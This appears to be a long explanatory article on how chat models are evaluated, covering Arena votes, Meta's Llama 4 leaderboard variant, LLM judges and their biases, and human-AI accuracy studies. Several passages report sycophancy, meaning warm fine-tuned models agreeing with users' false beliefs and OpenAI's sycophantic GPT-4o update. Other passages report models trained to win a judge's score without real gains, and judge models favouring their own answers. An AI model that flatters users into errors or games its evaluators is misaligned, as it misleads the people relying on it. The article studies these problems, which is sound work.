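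The researchers also trained three of the models on the same answers rewritten in a cold, terse style. Error rates then rose by no more than 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. The warm models wrote somewhat shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the cause is how people write. Friends soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to sound like a friend may learn these habits too.

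Apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU, the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K's mathematics problems. A developer who checked only those two tests would have missed the damage. The researchers measured it with other tests that had fixed answers, but these needed questions on which a friendly model might agree with a falsehood, preferably accompanied by the kind of personal remark that people make in conversation.

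It is less clear whether users would vote for the warm models. People rated the models' answers as warmer, but they did not rate which answers they preferred. Arena voters tend to favour very positive answers, but when Fradkin and colleagues held accuracy, length and other features equal, a positive tone raised an answer's win rate only to 51%. If people did prefer the warm models, they would probably be responding to the tone and missing the errors. Few users can check a medical answer, and someone who already holds a false belief has little reason to check.

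### Llama 4 had one version for voters and another for everyone else

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a chat model that anyone could download. In its launch announcement, quoted on a blog by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Meta reported an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That rating put it near the top of the leaderboard, but the version people could download was a different one.

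Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Arena changed its rules, published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, and added the public version to the site. Wiggers, in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, reported that the public version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

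AINews reported that Meta said it tries out many variants and that this one was "optimized for conversationality". Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental".

The votes were genuine. Visitors compared answers from two unnamed models and preferred the experimental model's. But readers mistook the 1417 for a rating of the model they could download. Meta had entered a model built to win votes, which is a form of gaming, and it seems to have worked largely through style. This doesn't prove that the experimental version was less accurate than the public one. Someone who enjoys long, chatty answers might reasonably have wanted it, and Meta could have avoided most of the criticism by releasing it.

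### Private tests and the best of many scores

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Arena doesn't publish the scores of models that remain private, so a developer can test many variants, release the one with the highest rating, and never disclose the others. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few comparisons.

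Picking the highest of many ratings can help a developer because the chosen variant may have scored well by luck, or because voters may really like it more.

Luck alone inflates a rating even if all the variants are identical. The highest of $N$ noisy ratings lies above the true value by an average of

$$\text{excess} = c_N \times \text{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error of one rating and $c_N$ grows slowly, from about 1.54 for 10 copies to 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. For a model that wins about half of its $n$ votes, the standard error is roughly $348/\sqrt{n}$ rating points. That gives:

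| Identical copies tested | Average excess, 1,100 votes each | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 21 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 24 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues reported larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of ratings. In Arena's own simulation, with 50 copies and 3,000 votes, the excess was about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. New votes also reduce the excess, and another 3,000 votes on the chosen model would halve it.

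Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, as Arena pointed out. A difference of a few places on the leaderboard can therefore mean very little.

Real differences between variants matter more than luck. If 27 variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above the average, and more votes won't remove that lead. Arena distinguishes a better variant from a lucky score in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

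That answer is fair if the qualities that win votes also make a model good. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well on the company's internal measures. The versions received ratings of 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. Voters may have noticed a strength that the internal measures missed or simply preferred one version's style, but a company that picks the winner gets the higher rating in either case.

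Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address this incentive. If companies can test dozens of models and keep all but one score secret, they have good reason to optimise for the leaderboard, and the public loses useful information about how the other models did. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit private tests, for instance to three at a time per company.

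The researchers also argue that Arena gives some companies more material to train on. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an LLM, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. That's correct, but training on Arena's prompts would probably help at least somewhat on Arena too, since Arena-Hard's questions come from Arena.

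Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. Singh and colleagues found that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, while Arena, responding to a similar figure, said that open models received 40.9%. Arena's figure includes models with public parameters but private training data. Singh and colleagues put the share for those models at 29.7%, so their total for both kinds is 38.6%.

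Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could use it, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It did agree that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the rating provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. This deals well with lucky scores, but companies can still select for whatever voters like.

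### Why votes that reward accuracy can still favour a less accurate model

Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy affects votes more than any style feature they measured, which is a good reason to reject the idea that voters judge only style. But the finding compares a large difference in accuracy with typical differences in style, and large differences in accuracy aren't that common. About 15% of the answers had an accuracy score of 3 or less, and about 69% scored 7 or more. If the two scores in a comparison were unrelated, about one pair in five would match a bad answer with a good one. The real share is probably lower, because both models tend to do badly on hard questions. By contrast, almost every pair differs in length.

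The size of the warmth effect makes a useful example. Suppose two models give equally good answers, except that one gets an additional 7.4% of questions badly wrong, scoring 3 where the other scores 10. By Fradkin and colleagues' estimates, an average user picks the wrong answer over the right one about 21% of the time. The less accurate model therefore wins

$$0.926 \times 50\% + 0.074 \times 21\% \approx 47.9\%$$

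of all comparisons, which puts it about 15 rating points behind. Using emoji in every answer would be enough to make that up. The voters in this example do punish errors, and most of them choose correctly when an error appears. The errors are just too rare to outweigh a small advantage that is present every time.

A doctor or a lawyer might reject a model for making 7.4% more serious errors. Vote totals can't reflect this, because each comparison counts the same whether the mistake concerns a film or a drug dose.

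### Are voters getting better at spotting errors?

There is little direct evidence from 2026. Fradkin and colleagues published their study in November, but its votes date from 2024 and 2025. The votes Chen and colleagues analysed are even older. The voters in that older data became harsher. If they had also become better at spotting errors, the stronger model in each pair should have won a growing share of the votes that picked a winner, but that share didn't grow in 2024.

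Surge AI rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer contained a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it benefits when people distrust volunteers' votes. Its figure is also hard to reconcile with the larger studies. If every vote were a choice between two answers, 52% disagreement would mean that voters did no better than a coin toss, but voters in Fradkin and colleagues' data clearly favour accurate answers over very inaccurate ones. Some of the disagreements may be about ties or taste.

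Experiments outside Arena give more reason to doubt that people catch errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, those who trusted it more or felt familiar with the topic did worse. Scepticism and digital literacy helped.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models and human advisors tried to persuade people of an answer. A record of helpful advice made the language models more persuasive, but it did not make the humans more persuasive. The humans benefited most clearly from arguing for the correct answer. Arena voters have two protections that the people in these experiments lacked. They don't see the models' names, so they can't rely on a model's reputation, and if the two answers contradict each other, they know that at least one is wrong.

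*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 responses sampled from people's conversations with AI models. Only 12 made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many conversations contain no factual claims, and that people often overlook errors when there are some. One user, an expert on Italian comics, did catch the model inventing things after questioning it persistently about the subject.

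## Can an automatic test be made to follow user preference?

Developers can't collect thousands of votes every time they change a model, so they want an automatic test that ranks models as users would. Researchers have tried to build one in two ways. The first uses the open-ended requests people make, but an LLM judges the answers instead of human voters. The second uses fixed questions with known answers and gives some more weight than others.

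### Four tests with an LLM judge

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench's questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then, in a follow-up, rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each answer out of ten, and the average is the model's score.

AlpacaEval compares answers instead of marking them one at a time. Its 805 instructions resemble what people typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

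This score was easy to raise by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a formula to the judge's verdicts on each model:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

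Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over its opponent, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, $\sigma$ is the spread of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one, and the logistic function turns the sum into a probability.

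The software then sets $\Delta$ to zero and recalculates the win rate as if both answers had been equally long. Suppose the model's advantage is 0.2, length adds 0.6, and difficulty adds nothing. The win rate is then 69% before the correction and 55% after it. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the instructions to be concise or detailed.

According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Arena-Hard's makers grouped 200,000 prompts from Arena's visitors into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or requiring specialist knowledge. The makers discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics with a low average count, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

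For each of these 500 prompts, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer. It then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, and repeats the comparison with the two answers in reverse order. A Bradley–Terry calculation turns the 1,000 verdicts into the tested model's win rate against the older GPT-4.

The choice of prompts strongly affects how closely a test's rankings match Arena's. The same selection method, applied to another collection of ChatGPT conversations, chose 250 prompts that ranked models much as Arena did, with a rank correlation of 0.915. For 250 random prompts from that collection, the correlation was only 0.455.

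In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) criticised Arena-Hard because over 57% of its prompts involve coding. They drew 1,024 tasks from about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT, keeping roughly the original mix of subjects. They removed tasks that three language models all rated easy, and people reviewed the rest.

Each WildBench task has a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. For example, one user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history, and the questions cover whether the essay meets each requirement. The judge compares the tested model's answer with those of three other models of different strengths. In each comparison, the tested model gets 1 point if its answer is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, -0.5 if slightly worse, and -1 if much worse. A slight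 win becomes a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. WildBench also has a cheaper version in which the judge scores each answer on its own, from 1 to 10.

### How often judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of MT-bench answers with those of 58 people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time.

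These figures don't mean that GPT-4 judges better than a person. Suppose 90% of people prefer the same answer to a question. Two random people will agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a random person 90% of the time. If people agree with one another 81% of the time, such a judge could agree with them at most 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is close to that limit. The difference between 85% and 81% could also be due to chance, since the 81% comes from only 479 comparisons.

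Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons, including those in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With these included as ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. A judge is therefore least reliable for comparing models of similar quality, such as two versions of the same assistant.

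Some of the judges' mistakes follow a pattern. To test for *position bias*, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%. This was a hard test, because the two answers were often almost equally good. The usual remedy is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

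They also tested for *verbosity bias*, a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. They took 23 answers with a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list at the start, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time, but the AlpacaEval results show that a GPT-4 judge can still reward length when the extra text has some content.

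Models used as judges may also favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure of the cause. Using judges from different companies helps. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro raised Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena from 0.932 to 0.965 and reduced its slight tilt towards OpenAI's models.

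### Do the high correlations with Arena last?

Dubois and colleagues reported that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, across 38 models. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) checked several such tests against Arena's rankings of 23 models in April 2025. They found lower correlations than the tests' makers had reported, and suggested that stronger models are harder to rank. The size of the drop depends on the test and on which Arena ranking it is meant to match:

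| Test | Arena ranking | At release | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.815 |
| Arena-Hard | Ordinary | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard with style control | Style-controlled | 0.986 | 0.882 |

The comparison isn't exact, because Arena-Hard's release figures come from English votes only and the 0.986 comes from votes on hard prompts. Still, Arena-Hard matched the ordinary ranking about as well as before, while AlpacaEval did much worse. AlpacaEval's correlation had already looked lower in April 2024, when Arena-Hard's makers measured it at 0.919 on 20 of Arena's top models. By 2025, length control no longer helped AlpacaEval, whose correlation without it was 0.839.

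IFEval, which doesn't use a judge, did just as well as Arena-Hard. It consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Its correlation with the style-controlled ranking was 0.919, compared with 0.905 for Arena-Hard's ordinary scores. With 23 models, that difference is far too small to matter. Averaging each model's ranks on the two tests raised the correlation to 0.946, so each test seems to measure something that the other doesn't.

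These correlations are high partly because the models differ so much, ranging from 10th to 119th place on Arena. Among the 12 highest-ranked models, the published scores give a correlation of only 0.62 for Arena-Hard, 0.50 for IFEval and 0.34 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Range restriction, which weakens the link between knowledge tests and votes, also affects LLM judges. A developer can use these automatic tests to tell a strong model from a weak one, but they are much less useful for choosing among strong models.

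Liu and colleagues also tried ranking models by how well they judge other models' answers. Their test, AlignEval, has 2,671 pairs of answers and measures how often a model's choices match those of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When averaged with IFEval ranks, AlignEval ranks also reached a correlation of 0.946. However, a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it to judge well without improving its own answers.

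The lowest correlations come from Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They used a newer version of Arena-Hard with 750 prompts and 22 models. They repeated the ranking with each model in turn as the *anchor*, the fixed opponent that every other model faces. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average correlation with Arena was 0.480.

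That figure is a Kendall correlation, while the figures from Dubois, Liu and their colleagues are Spearman correlations. The two run from −1 to +1 but measure agreement differently. Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs of models, and Spearman's $\rho$ uses the distance $d$ between each model's places in the two rankings of $n$ models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

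Suppose two tests rank five models identically, except that two neighbours swap places. One of the ten pairs is in the opposite order, so Kendall's correlation is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$. Two models have each moved one place, so Spearman's is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. WildBench used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. It reported correlations with Arena of 0.98 for pairwise comparisons and 0.95 for answers marked individually. Figures from these three measures aren't comparable with one another.

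At release, Arena-Hard had a Spearman correlation of 0.932 with Arena and a Kendall correlation of 0.800. The later figure of 0.480 is a Kendall correlation, so it is comparable to the 0.800. The share of model pairs that the test put in the same order as Arena fell from 90% to 74%. This is a large drop, but the models, the judge and some of the prompts had also changed.

The choice of anchor made some difference. The correlation was lowest, at 0.324, when the anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the group. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two models both lose to o3, the result reveals little about which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend an anchor of middling ability. They estimate that even with a good anchor, reliably detecting a 55% to 45% advantage between two models would take about 1,000 prompts.

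But the anchor can't be the main reason for the low correlations. When the judges compared every model with every other, which needs no anchor, the correlation with Arena was still only between 0.33 and 0.51, depending on the judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, rankings that used an anchor had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from all pairs. The judge ranked the models fairly consistently with or without an anchor, but in a different order from Arena's voters.

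An automatic test can still agree closely with user preference on recent models. In the 2026 votes on *RSI Arena*'s ten assistants, WildBench had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratings. Its makers had separately reported the same figure. A correlation measured at release is evidence about particular models, prompts and judges, so a developer has to check it again when any of them changes.

### Do judges reward style over correctness?

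A test can match votes and still be a poor measure of quality. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that LLM judges give too much weight to style and too little to facts and safety. They had Arena-Hard's judge rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and give an overall verdict. Most of the tested models were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different fine-tuning. Across four judges, the average correlation with overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

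The 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that based its style rating on its general impression of an answer would produce the same number, even if that impression came from the answer's accuracy. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't independent.

Their other experiment is more convincing because they changed the answers themselves. They altered all of the best-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and measured how much its score fell:

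| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The changes aren't equally large, since a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence and a factual error may affect only one. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that may have missed some of the errors. Even so, a test that lowers the score by only 13% when every answer contains an important error is a poor check on accuracy.

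This seems to conflict with what Li, Zhou and colleagues found, which is that GPT-4 Turbo penalizes severe errors more than Arena's voters do. But in their study GPT-4 Turbo had identified the errors itself, while Feuer and colleagues planted errors that the judge had to find. Both results make sense if judges penalize the errors they detect but miss many others.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. It did so even on problems it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the wrong answer misled it. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem on its own and then received that solution as a reference.

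A judge that misses errors may still predict votes well, because voters miss errors too. A judge that penalizes sarcasm may as well, since most people would dislike a sarcastic assistant. But some evidence suggests that judges agree less with tests of correctness than voters do. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena's ratings correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, while Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.51. Eight models are too few to be confident about the difference.

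The risk grows when developers train models to score well with an automatic judge. Feuer and colleagues applied DPO, a preference optimization method, to a Llama model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, which on its own would suggest a model more than twice as good. But its average rose by only 5 points on safety tests and about 2 on instruction-following tests, and it fell from 23.6 to 21.8 on knowledge tests.

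Style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting, answers part of the objection. In the Arena-Hard paper, telling Llama-3.1-70B to give more detailed answers raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored lower than the ordinary one, 39.8 against 41.7. But style control doesn't adjust for tone, and it can't help a judge recognise a false statement in an answer of ordinary length.

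### Giving fixed questions different weights

An LLM judge isn't needed if the answers to fixed questions already contain enough information about what users like. An ordinary test score counts every question equally, but some questions may be much better than others at predicting preferences. Gutierrez and colleagues developed a method called BenchAlign that learns a weight for each question. The score of model $i$ becomes

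$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i,m},$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is the model's result on question $m$ (for example, 1 if right and 0 if wrong) and $w_m$ is the question's weight. To learn the weights, the method needs a target ranking of some models by preference. It then looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

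The sum covers every pair of models in which $i$ ranks above $j$ in the target. If the preferred model's score is 2 higher, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. Equal scores add 0.69, and a score 2 lower adds 2.13. Training therefore focuses on pairs that the test ranks in the wrong order. The loss uses the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry formula, with test scores in place of ratings.

Suppose two models each get one of two questions right, but not the same one, so their ordinary scores are equal. If the first model ranks higher in the target, training raises the weight of the question it got right and lowers the weight of the other. Over thousands of questions and models, training gives more weight to questions that preferred models tend to answer correctly. A weight can be negative, so that a correct answer lowers the score.

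Gutierrez and colleagues used 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and results from 4,364 models. No group of people had ranked that many models, so the target came from reward models. These scored each model's answers to the IFEval prompts, and the researchers ranked the models by those scores. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. Two reward models that both score helpfulness gave very different results:

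| How the test scores models | Correlation with ArmoRM's ranking | Correlation with GPT2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All questions count equally | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| The best single task out of 52 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Weights learned by BenchAlign | 0.71 | 0.33 |

With ArmoRM as the target, the share of model pairs in the right order rose from 54%, barely better than chance, to 78%. This shows that the answers contained useful information that was lost in the ordinary average, and that weights from small models can work for much larger ones. But with the GPT2 reward model as the target, the learned weights put 62% of pairs in the right order, no better than the best single task.

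Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a benchmark that already has some positive correlation with the target. The two reward models also disagree too much for both to be close to what people find helpful. The experiment includes no human votes to show which one is closer, so the correlation of 0.71 with ArmoRM can't be taken as the correlation with users' preferences.

Using real votes as the target would be harder. The researchers needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to learn good weights when they didn't know which models and questions would be most useful. As few as 20 models were sometimes enough, but the researchers found the right 20 only by trying many groups and checking the results. The Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed covered only 105 models. The number of questions is easier to reduce, since 1,500 well-chosen ones worked about as well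 as the full set.

Reweighting also can't separate two models that get exactly the same questions right. If fine-tuning makes a model's explanations clearer but doesn't change its test results, its score stays the same even if every user prefers the new version. In practice, fine-tuning usually changes some results, and BenchAlign can use those changes if they correlate with better answers. A developer who improves only the explanations would still need a person or an LLM judge to read them.

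## What should be measured to say that one chat model is better?

Before calling one chat model better than another, a developer must define "better" and check that the chosen measure matches that definition. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality, which nobody can measure directly, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. In *RSI Arena*, one assistant scored 2.3% on a science test, mostly because it left out the required last line, so its score had almost no construct validity as a measure of scientific knowledge.

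*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts performance elsewhere, usually in real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper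 agreed only moderately.

"Quality" in a chat model is especially loosely defined. Under a standard check that Kearns describes, tests of one ability should agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. Several tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should rank models in a similar order. Chat quality does poorly on this check. When Arena compared models' ratings from votes with ratings based on the truth of their claims, it found only a weak positive correlation. A single number for quality therefore mixes at least two things, voters' preferences and factual accuracy, and people disagree about which should count.

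### The case for preference

An assistant exists to help the person using it, and that person usually knows best what they wanted. Someone who asks for a wedding speech can tell at once whether the draft sounds like them, which can't be checked against an answer key. A user's vote also covers qualities that no test maker thought to list. On this view, a developer who chooses a model that users like less because it has a higher test score has mistaken the score for the goal of helping users.

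The weakness of preference votes is that people cast them after reading an answer but before acting on it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update pleased its early users, but OpenAI still judged that it served them badly.

Someone who defends user preference as the measure can reply that the standard should be what users would choose if they knew about the errors and their consequences. This is more plausible, but the defender has to give up much of the original position. Votes become evidence about informed preferences, and someone has to check the facts to know when that evidence is misleading.

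### The case for correctness

People often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't check the reply. If a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine in a clear and friendly paragraph, the patient has no reason to vote against it. A test with an answer key would catch the mistake however well the model wrote.

Users' impressions can also depend on what they expected. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people to rate a model's usefulness, ease of use and intelligence before and after working with it, and found that the ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. Blind voting avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't help voters recognise a false statement.

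Correctness alone is too narrow a measure of which chat model is better. A model that declines every question never says anything false, but it doesn't help users. Many requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no correct answer, and a correct answer can still be too long or too technical to use.

### The case for measuring what people accomplish

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers should measure how much better people achieve their goals with a model's help. Under this standard, a model loses credit for giving a patient the wrong dose, and also for giving a correct explanation that nobody can follow. It gains credit for abilities that ordinary tests neglect, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier research in which making a model as accurate as possible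 on its own could worsen people's results with it, because its errors became harder for them to predict.

The proposal by Kulveit and colleagues requires researchers to recruit people, pay them and wait for results, while a fixed test takes minutes. But they say not every version of a model needs a full study. They suggest fixed tests for basic screening, simulated users for quick comparisons, and real participants for models close to release.

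A harder objection is that the result depends on the people as well as the model. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people saw a model's advice but couldn't discuss it. On every question the model got wrong, people did worse with the advice than without it. So their accuracy with AI depended on their own skill, how much they relied on the model, and how often it was wrong. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a pilot in which cognitive ability predicted how accurately people forecast alone, but not who did well with AI.

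A developer therefore has to test a model with people like its intended users. The position still holds, because real users will also differ in how much they trust the model, but no study of this kind can give a model one score that applies to everyone.

### ChatBench put people between the question and the model

The best evidence for studying people and models together comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which had people answer 396 MMLU questions by talking to a chat model. Because the questions had answer keys, the researchers could compare the accuracy of the model alone, the person alone and both together.

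The questions covered elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios. Chang and colleagues removed questions that had failed either an earlier review for errors or their own check. They recruited 650 people for the main study and paid each $5, plus 10 cents for every correct answer. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Half the participants went straight to the chatbot, and the other half first tried each question themselves.

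To test the models alone, the researchers pasted in the full question with its options, let the model reply freely, and had GPT-4o extract the chosen answer. They repeated this 50 times for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the joint results from people who went straight to the chatbot:

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | Together | People alone | Llama alone | Together |
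|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

The first three columns of figures are for the participants who had GPT-4o, and the last three for those who had Llama.

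GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone. The lead shrank to 9 points when people worked with the models, or to 5 when people had tried the question first. Someone choosing between the two for a phone or a laptop might accept losing 5 points to get a smaller model, but not 25.

Those smaller gaps slightly understate GPT-4o's advantage, because the people who had Llama happened to do better on their own, by about 3 points on average. Among those who went straight to the chatbot, GPT-4o raised accuracy by about 20 points and Llama by about 8. That 12-point difference is still only half the difference between the models when tested alone.

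### Why the models' own accuracy was a poor guide

Chang and colleagues also compared results question by question. The correlation between the model's accuracy on its own and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. If people had submitted the model's usual answer, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even allowing for the small number of people per question. A formula that used both the model's accuracy and people's accuracy without the model did better, but its correlation was still only 0.63 for people who went straight to the chatbot.

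The main reason is that people often didn't give the model the same question as the benchmark. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly and submits the model's answer. Many people asked a related but different question, or left out a fact needed to solve the problem.

This did the most harm on questions that a model could reliably answer alone. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations where the person ended up wrong even though GPT-4o alone had been right on all 50 tries. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, so people ignoring good advice was the less common problem. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%.

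People also corrected the models, which is why Llama lost so little accuracy in conversation. On moral scenarios, Llama scored 49% alone and people using it scored 72%, but participants in that group scored 79% by themselves. Across the study, when people tried a question first and then used a chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

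The traditional way of scoring MMLU predicted the joint results even less well. When the models had to answer with a single letter after five worked examples, their scores differed from the joint results by an average of 21 points, versus 10 for free replies. On high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% with the letter method and 85% with free replies. Letting a chat model answer in its normal way therefore removes some of the gap between benchmarks and real use.

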